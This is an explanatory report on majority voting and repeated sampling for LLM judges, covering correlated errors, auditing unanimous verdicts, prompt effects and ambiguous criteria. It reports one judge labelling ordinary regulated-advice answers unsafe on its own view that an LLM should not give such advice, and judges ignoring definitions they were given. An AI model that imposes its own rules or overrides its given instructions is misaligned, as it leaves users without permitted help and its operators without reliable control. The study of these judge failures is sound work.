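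The zero is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the same nine calls to sort the requirements into groups and to score the nine-vote majority. Every requirement in the lower group therefore had to be wrong at nine votes. Suppose the judge has a 0.6 chance of being right on a requirement. It will be right in four or fewer of nine calls 27% of the time, and the requirement will then count as a certain error, although nine new calls would produce the right majority 73% of the time. A company can avoid this exaggeration by sorting items with one set of calls and scoring the vote on another.

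Even so, most of the lower group are probably real, repeated errors. An accuracy of 10.5% is less than one right call in nine, so at least half of those requirements had at most one right call.

The size of the 3.6-point fall is less certain. The score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements in each of four categories, and only 17% of the coding requirements were unmet. If the tested fifth had the same mix, it contained about 29 unmet requirements, and each would move the score by nearly two points on average. A few requirements could therefore explain the whole fall. The published figures imply that plain accuracy fell much less between seven and nine votes, from about 80.4% to 80.2%.

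### Harm behind a stable average

A small change in total accuracy can hide many gains and losses on individual questions. Bahuguna counted these on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one answer with that of a 64-answer vote.

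Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved gained more on average than the others lost. The largest loss on one question was 47 percentage points and the largest gain was 70. Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before testing the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on a similar share of those 151 questions, 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

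These percentages count any decline, however small. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a 64-answer vote will reduce its accuracy on that question to almost zero, and this counts as much as a loss of 47 points on another question. Llama was also barely better than guessing, which would score 25%. The result shows that many items can get worse while the average improves, but for a judge that is right on most items, the share that get worse should be much smaller.

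The items that voting judges less accurately may have something in common, which is a problem for a company. Suppose the judge tends to overlook medical advice about food supplements and correctly answers "yes" on only 30% of calls for such replies. It would flag about 30 out of 100 with one call per reply, but only about ten with a majority of nine votes. Someone reading the flagged replies would then be less likely to notice that the judge was missing a whole type of advice.

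*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, a vote's accuracy on a problem approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Accuracy on a whole test therefore approaches the share of problems for which the most common answer is right.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B gave 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with little improvement after about 64 samples. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems, so on about 43% of all the problems the model produced the right answer but voting did not select it.

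More than half of the answers were right on only 20% of the mathematics problems. The other 25 points of the vote's accuracy came from problems where the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered. The limit on accuracy would be lower for a judge with two labels, because its wrong answers would all be the same.

Voting can also do harm when the samples scatter across several answers. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), small Qwen and Gemma models gave an average of three or four different answers in five samples. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Requiring a larger lead would catch many of these errors, but it would miss those of a yes-or-no judge that returns the wrong label in all five samples.

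Another approach is to override the majority when a different sampled answer looks better. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often that could work on 150 questions, with three models and 16 responses to each question. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases. In the rest, no selection method could have found it.

### How often high agreement is wrong

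Companies often treat agreement among samples as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family at temperature 1, with questions taken from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. The full dataset contains 265,000 answers.

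The table covers GPQA results where at least 80% of the 50 answers matched. It gives ranges for GPT-4.1 mini answering directly because three of the comparisons included it.

| Model | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answering directly | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 59% | 28% |
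| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with one another most often, but their agreement was almost useless as a sign of correctness. The majority answer was wrong on 52% of all results and on 48% of those with high agreement. Across all models and both tests, the correlation between agreement and correctness was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

The course data do not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test with known versions. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1's answers again matched each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, and each model's majority answers were right 48% of the time. Ding also asked three Claude models each question ten times. When at least 80% of the answers matched, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20%.

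These rates should not be applied directly to a judge, because the questions are difficult, most of the GPT runs asked for an answer without reasoning, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong. They do show that 80% agreement is better evidence of a correct answer for some models than for others. In Bahuguna's data, when at least 75% of Qwen's answers matched, the majority was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with about 30% at lower agreement. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly worse than at lower agreement.

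#### Why wrong answers agree

Independent calls can still agree on a wrong answer, because they all use the same model, prompt and reply. If the judge has a 0.9 probability of wrongly returning "yes" on a reply, ten calls will usually produce about nine wrong verdicts.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this can explain. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent answers with those probabilities and compared the agreement with that in a held-out run. With five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement among wrong answers. With Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between the participants' prompts could account for the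 rest.

The probabilities of the final tokens do not reveal which samples are wrong either. Bahuguna examined Qwen answers that disagreed with the model's own majority on a question, and found that when the model wrote the answer, it typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already determined the answer. A confident final token in one call therefore does not mean that another call would reach the same verdict.

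### Legal documents and proofs

Contract review is closer to a company's labelling work than a science exam is. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, models read a confidentiality agreement and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The voting test used Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options.

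On 30 contracts, with one statement each, three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points. Three calls that varied the other statements in the prompt, or the labels requested, changed it by +0.2 to +1.1 points. On another 93 contracts, varied calls changed it by −1.0 to +0.4 points. Every confidence interval included zero, and three calls cost about three times as much as one.

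Voting could correct little because the models repeated many of their errors in every call. On the 93 contracts, 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors and 74% of Jev's were on statements for which all twelve calls gave the same wrong label. When all twelve calls agreed, the label was right 92% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, 89% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 86% for Gemini and 80% for Jev. Most of Jev's unanimous errors were on statements that the contract did not mention, each of which it labelled either "supported" in all twelve calls or "contradicted" in all twelve.

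Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found a similar limit when judges checked mathematical proofs. They wanted to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. With 16 votes from GPT-OSS-120B, they could reject 38% of the invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems while meeting this requirement. A single call could not meet it, whereas voting let them adjust the share of "reject" votes needed to reject a proof. But the improvement levelled off as they increased the number of votes to 64.

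Nie and colleagues got better results by having the model propose specific errors in the whole proof and in parts of it, then asking in separate calls whether each error was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. At the same 5% limit, this method rejected 70% of the invalid Putnam solutions. On research-level problems the share rose from 36% to 58%, and the method also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. The researchers set the thresholds for both methods on the test data, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

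A company could adapt the idea by asking its judge to quote every sentence that might be medical advice, then checking each quoted sentence against the criterion in a separate call. The tests on proofs don't show that this would work for medical advice, so the company would need to test it on labelled replies.

### Auditing unanimous verdicts

The only direct way to find repeated errors is to compare a sample of verdicts, including unanimous ones, with reference labels. Suppose 8,500 of 10,000 replies get unanimous votes and 5% of those are wrong, while 30% of the 1,500 split votes are wrong. Reviewing every split vote would correct 450 errors but miss the 425 among the unanimous votes.

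The company should draw separate random samples of replies with unanimous "yes" verdicts and replies with unanimous "no" verdicts, because medical advice is rare and a combined sample would contain few "yes" verdicts. If it finds five errors in a sample of 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it finds none, the upper limit is still about 3%.

For the "no" replies, that limit is too loose. If 9,000 replies have unanimous "no" votes, 3% of them is 270, almost as many as the 300 cases of medical advice in the earlier example. A sample of 600 with no errors would lower the limit to about 0.5%, or 45 replies. The company can also find missed cases more efficiently by searching the "no" replies for drug names, symptoms and doses, and having people label the matches. Because the matches are not a random sample, they can reveal a type of error but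 not its overall rate.

The reference labels need checking too. In the study of coding requirements, an outside team and an internal group labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked all the disagreements to produce the final labels. Against these, the internal group scored 86.2% on the coding requirements, while the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. An audit with one person labelling each reply could therefore attribute that person's mistakes to the judge.

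A second person should label some of the replies on which the first person and the judge agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the audit in the judge's favour, because nobody would find the errors that the first person and the judge share. If the errors follow a pattern, such as missed advice about supplements, the company can revise the prompt or criterion and test the change on new replies.

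### Changing the order and the prompt

Repeating an identical call doesn't remove a bias towards an option's position, so the company should vary the position if its judge chooses between options. Ding shuffled the four answers to 48 GPQA questions and had each model answer 50 times in every order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Shuffling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The high agreement in the original order therefore came partly from a preference for certain letters.

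The rule for combining verdicts from the two orders affects the result. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, use a judge to decide whether a speech transcript has the same meaning as a reference text. Each of three rounds presents the texts in both orders and passes only if both verdicts are "same". The final label is "same" if at least two rounds pass. This protects against a judge that returns "same" in only one order, but it also makes "same" harder to reach. If every call independently returns "same" with probability 0.8, a round passes 64% of the time and the final label is "same" only 70% of the time. A majority vote over three calls would return "same" 90% of the time, with half as many calls.

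Rewording the prompt can change which label a judge gives most often. In the study of coding requirements, a stricter prompt raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8, far more than voting did for any judge, but it lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2. On requirements for research reports, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 2.6 points. The company therefore has to test each wording on labelled examples for its own judge and criterion.

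*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied samples improve a majority vote only if they make the right answer more likely than every other answer. With two labels, its average probability must rise above one half. Adding three poor prompts to a good one can turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

Some errors also persist through rewording. Bahuguna cites a separate 2026 paper by Zhang and others, which tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models were right about 90% of the time, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 80% across rewordings.

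### Why different models can share errors

Using several models helps when they make mistakes on different items. The strongest judges in the study of coding requirements, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, largely did. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions on coding agents as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

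Judges with low error overlap can still make correlated errors. If overlap is the number of items both judges get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong, two independent judges that each err on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%. With an overlap of 16%, both would be wrong on about 2.8% of items instead of 1%. A majority of three such judges would then be wrong on between 2.8% and 8.3% of items, depending on how often all three fail together. That is better than the 10% for a single judge, but may be much worse than the 2.8% expected from three judges with independent errors.

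Models can share errors because they learned from similar text, absorbed the same misconceptions or respond to the same ambiguity in an item. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions. They chose the same wrong option on ten of these (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the difference for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, though the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

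With only two labels, judges that are both wrong always give the same label. The important question is therefore how often they fail on the same items. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics to express this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They cite Kohli's measurements of nine judge models, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2, so the panel's average verdict was about as precise as that of two independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

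The formula describes the precision of an average, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, but it still helps in choosing a panel. If a fourth model nearly always fails on the same labelled replies as the first three, it adds cost but little information. Weak models can also outvote a stronger one, so the company should compare the panel with its best single judge rather than with the average of its members.

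### Where a few votes are a cheap gain

Despite these problems, many judges still benefit from voting if the number of votes is limited. If most items have p above one half for the right label and the errors are mostly random, the early votes correct far more labels than they make wrong. Three votes improved all six judges of coding requirements, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The gains were smaller on research reports, at 0.2 to 0.9 points for five judges, and the sixth lost 0.2 points.

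Voting can also help a great deal when single answers are poor. In the data Bay and Yearick analysed, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 77% to 87%. Even in Bahuguna's experiment, where most questions got worse, total accuracy rose for both models. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers had settled also cut the number of samples by 60% compared with always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

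Using fewer votes also limits how much voting can harm any one item. A majority of three can lower the chance of a right label by at most 9.6 percentage points, which happens when a single sample has about a 0.21 chance of being right. A majority of nine can lower it by about 20 points. If the labelled pilot shows a gain from three votes and little more from nine, the company can save up to six calls per reply and spend the money on labels for unanimous verdicts.

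## When a criterion has several reasonable readings

Some votes split because the criterion can reasonably be read in more than one way, and these splits would remain even if the judge never made a mistake. "The reply gives medical advice" can be read broadly, to include general health information, or narrowly, to include only recommendations for a particular person. The headache reply meets the criterion on the broad reading but arguably not on the narrow one.

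A model may apply a broad reading of the criterion in one reasoning path and return "yes", but apply a narrow reading in another and return "no", even though both paths describe the reply correctly.

Suppose the judge uses the broad reading in 80% of its paths. Its votes will be unanimous where the two readings agree, and will split about eight to two on every reply that contains only general health information. A majority vote will label nearly all of those replies "yes", so the company's results will follow the broad reading, although nobody chose it and the final labels don't show that it was used.

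Voting can also turn a small change in the judge into a large change in the results. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 replies contain personal recommendations and another 1,200 contain only general health information. The current judge uses the broad reading in 55% of its paths, and an updated version uses it in 45%. The reported rate of medical advice would be:

| Votes per reply | Current judge | Updated judge |
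|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Majority of 3 | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Majority of 9 | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | 15% | 3% |

The replies are the same in both columns. With one call per reply, the update lowers the rate by 1.2 percentage points. With nine calls, it lowers the rate by three points, and the company might wrongly conclude that its chatbot has become more cautious.

### What early stopping hides

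The company can discover the narrow reading only if some path uses it and someone reads that path. If the minority label has probability m on each call, it appears at least once in n calls with probability 1 − (1 − m)^n. A first-to-k run stops when one label has k votes, so it misses the minority label only if the first k calls all return the other label. The same formula therefore applies with n = k.

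| Procedure | m = 20% | m = 10% | m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-to-2 | 36% | 19% | 10% |
| First-to-3 | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| Five calls | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| Ten calls | 89% | 65% | 40% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing the minority label, the company needs 14 calls if m is 20%, 29 if it is 10% and 59 if it is 5%.

These figures are for a single reply. Across the 1,200 replies with general health information, a judge that returned "no" on 20% of calls would produce about 590 first-to-3 runs with at least one "no". A company that stores and reads the reasoning will therefore see the narrow reading many times. But early stopping hides which replies are in dispute, because the other 610 or so runs end three to nothing and look as clear as a reply that every reading would label "yes".

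Vote counts also do not distinguish between readings that lead to the same label. The headache reply says that a doctor should look at a persistent headache. A path that uses the narrow reading might count this as a recommendation to the user and still return "yes". Suppose 50% of paths use the broad reading, 30% use the narrow reading and count the referral to a doctor, and 20% use the narrow reading and do not count it. The votes still split about eight to two, but the "yes" votes combine the first two positions. All three positions appear in 18% of three-call samples, 51% of five-call samples and 86% of ten-call samples.

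Sampled paths can vote unanimously while reading the criterion differently. Suppose the criterion is whether a reply gives medical advice. A reply that tells the user to take two ibuprofen tablets tonight meets it under every reading, so ten paths can all vote "yes" without agreeing on what medical advice is.

Judges can also agree on the facts and weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined pairs of responses chosen because 21 judge models disagreed about which was better. On those pairs, the models agreed on the overall winner 49.8% of the time, but on individual attributes, such as harmfulness, 84.3% of the time. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes. Agreement was lower on some attributes, and models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. The comparison is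 between models, but paths from one model could differ in the same way if the criterion combines several qualities without specifying how much each one matters.

### Forced choice and the wrong judge

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a criterion allows more than one reasonable label for an item. This can happen because the item lacks context or because the criterion defines its subject incompletely. Their main concern is how organisations choose a judge. Usually, several people label each item, the most common label becomes the reference label, and the organisation chooses the judge that matches the reference labels most often. Under forced choice, each person must pick one label even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is to ask each person for a response set, which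 contains every label they consider reasonable.

Forcing people to choose one label loses information. Imagine two groups of 100 people labelling the headache reply. In the first group, those who find both labels reasonable choose between them by tossing a coin.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
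| First group | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 80 |
| Second group | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 65 |

The two groups make identical forced choices, but a company that blocks a reply when at least 70% of people would accept "yes" should block it for the first group and not for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task covers every combination of labels, for example by adding a "maybe" option that raters are told to use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

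They then tested how much this matters, using eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. Each model labelled each item ten times under both forced-choice and response-set instructions. They used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, then checked how well that judge would decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how common a property is.

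The judges differed widely in how they handled items with two reasonable labels. When a judge chose the negative label for a summary's fluency under forced choice, it would also have accepted the positive one in an estimated 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge.

These differences changed the rankings. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight under forced choice. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. On fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. But on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one of the usual measures picked the judge that also best estimated how common the property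 was.

The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a probability that a person who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the judges. The size of the effect depends on this probability. When it was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. The usual measures, which compare one label with another, did worse even at low probabilities.

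Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when several labels fit. If that is not possible, they advise collecting response sets and comparing the share of people who accept each label with the share of judge calls that accept it. An organisation that already has forced-choice data can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their tests, 100 paired ratings were enough to select judges nearly as good as those chosen with full response sets. The company could do this with half of the 200 replies in its pilot.

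Combining people's labels into one reference label can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with people on summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes. When raters disagreed, the judges often appeared to match or surpass people if they were compared with the pooled label. Pooling smooths out the differences between raters, so agreement with a pooled label tends to be higher than agreement between two individuals. A fair comparison would measure a single person against the same pooled label, with that person's own rating removed from it.

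A judge, like a human rater, may need to be told explicitly that it can decline to choose. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people have no consensus, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. The models often stayed neutral when they answered the questions directly, but took sides much more often when they judged two opposing answers. In early tests, GPT-4o tended not to give a neutral answer unless the prompt listed one as an option. The company could add the label "depends on the reading", though the earlier results on tie votes suggest that how often the judge uses it will vary with the prompt.

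### Judges with different default readings

Models have different defaults, so using a second model does not settle which reading is right. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the safety of chatbot responses. Most of the queries asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. On the English versions, two judges agreed on safety 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04. On queries about violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.60. The researchers conclude that the models "do not share a common definition of safety".

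Much of the disagreement came from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe, explaining that an LLM should not give such advice at all, while the other five judges mostly labelled them safe. If five judges always answered "safe" and one always answered "unsafe", a random pair of judges would agree 67% of the time, which is not far from the observed figure. Haiku's labels also stayed fairly steady when the researchers reworded the responses, so asking it again would mostly produce the same label. A majority vote of the six judges would overrule Haiku without anyone having decided that its reading was wrong.

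A clearer prompt can make judges behave more alike. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved very differently under one prompt for detecting hallucinations and more alike under a more structured one. "Hallucination" can mean a false statement or any statement that the reference text does not support, so a true but unsupported detail counts only under the second definition. But Llama 3 8B began to miss many hallucinations under the structured prompts.

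The default reading also depends on the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows from law the distinction between reading a text narrowly, by its words, and broadly, by its purpose. Five open-weight models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Each model judged with an instruction to read the rule broadly, with an instruction to read it narrowly, and with neither. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the verdict given with neither usually matched the broad one. But most models leaned towards the narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. A company therefore cannot infer how a judge reads "medical advice" from how it reads another criterion.

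On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. He et al. took the five most disputed rules and tested 12 strategies for telling the models how to interpret them. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the prompt gave no strategy. Agreement improved on some rules with almost any strategy and on others with only a few, so instructions need to be tested on each criterion.

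People tend to disagree about the same texts as models do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and the three researchers independently applied the same written instructions, and the models disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the researchers. The wording of the instructions seems to have caused at least part of the disagreement, because when the team clarified a vague set, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. Difficult texts may also cause everyone to make more mistakes.

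### One rule among many

A company with ten criteria might put them all in one prompt to save calls, but this can change how the judge applies each one. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the headache reply. A parent asks whether a ten-year-old can safely take melatonin for sleep. The chatbot answers that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. One rule in the study forbids regulated advice.

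Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the response against that rule alone and found a violation. It reasoned that the response "crosses from general information into regulated medical advice", as quoted on Liao and colleagues' project page. When the same judge checked the rule alongside 56 others, it found no violation and mentioned at most a minor concern about a missing disclaimer.

The full experiment used six judges, 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers made every call five times at temperature 1. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when they appeared in the full list, and nearly all of these rates were lower. Many of the largest changes affected rules about style, such as being concise, but all six judges also became less likely to find a violation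 of a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

Repeating one prompt cannot reveal this effect. Ten calls with the full list might all return "no violation" while ten calls with the single rule all return "violation", and each vote would look reliable. To detect the effect, the company has to compare the two prompts on the same replies.

Liao and colleagues also compared the judge's verdict on the whole list with the verdict implied by checking each rule separately, where a single reported violation counts as a violation of the list. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57 rules. Part of this increase may arise because more checks create more chances for a false violation. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 checks would produce at least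 one false violation in 44% of harmless conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the judges became more lenient.

The study has no reference labels, so it does not show that the stricter verdict is correct. Lawyers often interpret a provision in light of those around it, and a neighbouring rule may legitimately limit what "advice" covers. But the company should decide whether it does and write that into the criterion.

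Requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the conflicts for three judges but increased them for two. Rewriting the list worked better for Gemma 4 31B, the only judge it was tested on. Two automatically revised lists removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4%. Both lists stated which rules took priority and when exceptions applied. It is safest to give an important criterion its own prompt, but doing this for ten criteria takes ten calls per reply instead of one.

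### Telling random variation from ambiguity

A split vote is not in itself a sign of ambiguity. In n independent calls with two labels, the probability of any disagreement is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.8, five calls are unanimous only 33% of the time, even if the criterion is clear and every minority vote is a random error. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies how often competent voters show visible dissent, defined as at least two votes on each side. At p = 0.8, this occurs in 26% of five-call votes and 62% of ten-call votes. At p = 0.9, the majority of 20 calls is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet 61% of 20-call votes show visible dissent.

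The formula is the same for p and 1 − p, so the size of a split does not show whether the majority is right. It doesn't show the cause either. A judge that uses the narrow reading in one path out of five and a judge that makes a random mistake in one path out of five both split eight to two on average. To tell them apart, the company has to read the reasoning and then change the criterion:

1. Collect the stored paths from the replies that split eight to two or closer. In the earlier pilot there were 34 such replies, with 340 paths. Add some paths from unanimous replies, where different readings may have led to the same label.
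2. Hide the verdicts and have two people group the paths by the reading each one states. They need separate groups for paths that state no reading and for paths that get the facts of the reply wrong.
3. Compare the groups with the verdicts.
4. Write a version of the criterion for each reading.
5. Run the original criterion and each new version again on the same replies, and see whether the splits close.

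For step 3, suppose forty calls on the headache reply gave 32 "yes" votes and eight "no" votes. The groups could look like this:

| Reading stated in the path | If the reading decides the verdict | If the errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 yes, 1 no | 24 yes, 6 no |
| Narrow | 2 yes, 7 no | 8 yes, 2 no |

Both columns have the same totals. In the first column, the verdict depends almost entirely on the reading. In the second, a fifth of the votes are "no" whichever reading appears in the path, so choosing a reading would not make the judge more consistent.

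For step 4, the broad version could be "the reply contains health information that a reader could act on, even if it is not specific to the user". The narrow version could be "the reply recommends a treatment for this user's own condition; general information and advice to see a doctor do not count". The narrow version also settles whether referrals count, a question that did not show up in the vote counts.

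The company should check that the versions really differ by finding replies that meet one but not the other. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about concrete cases, and it includes a prompt for this check. The prompt contains two versions of a policy and an instruction to write three short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. A person should confirm that each scenario meets both conditions.

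Step 5 includes the original criterion because the company chose these replies for their close votes, and some of those votes were close by chance. They will be less close in a second run, whatever the wording. Making ten new calls per version on each of the 34 replies would take 1,020 calls, which is enough to compare average agreement between the three versions. A conclusion about a single reply needs about forty calls per version, because at p = 0.8 ten calls are unanimous 11% of the time even if the rewrite changed nothing.

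| Result of the rerun | Likely cause of the original split | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The broad version gives "yes" and the narrow one "no", both with few dissenting votes | Two readings of the criterion | Choose a reading or report both |
| Both versions give the same label with few dissenting votes | Unclear wording that both versions fix | Use either version for replies of this kind |
| Both versions still split | Random variation, or an ambiguity that neither version addresses | Read more paths; use a vote if the remaining errors look random |
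| Verdicts barely change, even on the scenarios written to separate the versions | A judge that does not follow the definition | Change the labels or the judge |

Judges may keep applying their own reading of a criterion even when they are given another. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual test set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. With the original definition, they were about as accurate as with no definition. The judges evidently relied on what they had learned in training.

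Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar definition when it did not conflict with that training. When the prompt defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges labelled every example correctly. When the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but called the classes 1 and 2 and left out the word "safety", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still too few. The company could try using neutral labels in its rewritten criteria and avoiding the phrase "medical advice".

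A judge's written reasoning also doesn't always show what produced its verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found responses that a judge labelled "safe" even though its explanations mentioned a safety violation. The same judge sometimes took "explanation" to mean reasoning and sometimes to mean supporting evidence. Liao and colleagues could see only summaries of the internal reasoning for two of their six judges. A path may therefore contain one reading of the criterion even though something else produced the verdict. The rerun in step 5 is stronger evidence than the grouping in step 2, because it tests whether changing the definition changes the verdicts.

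### One reading or a distribution

Once the company knows that its criterion has two readings, it can choose one and write it down, or it can report the disagreement. Choosing one makes results comparable. In the example of 10,000 replies, the true rate is 3% under the narrow reading and 15% under the broad one, and a written definition should keep the reported rate from shifting between the two when the judge is updated. The findings of Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a written definition would also help human reviewers agree.

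However, Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but may no longer measure the intended concept. The criterion "the reply names a drug" would produce very stable labels, but it would flag a reply about the history of aspirin and miss one that tells a user with chest pain to rest and wait. Even a carefully written definition will not cover every case, so some replies will remain in dispute.

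The argument for reporting a distribution is that a single label misrepresents an item on which reasonable people differ. Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework to questions with a true answer and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues would leave the choice to whoever uses the labels, because a content moderator may want to block anything toxic under at least one reasonable reading, while another user may not.

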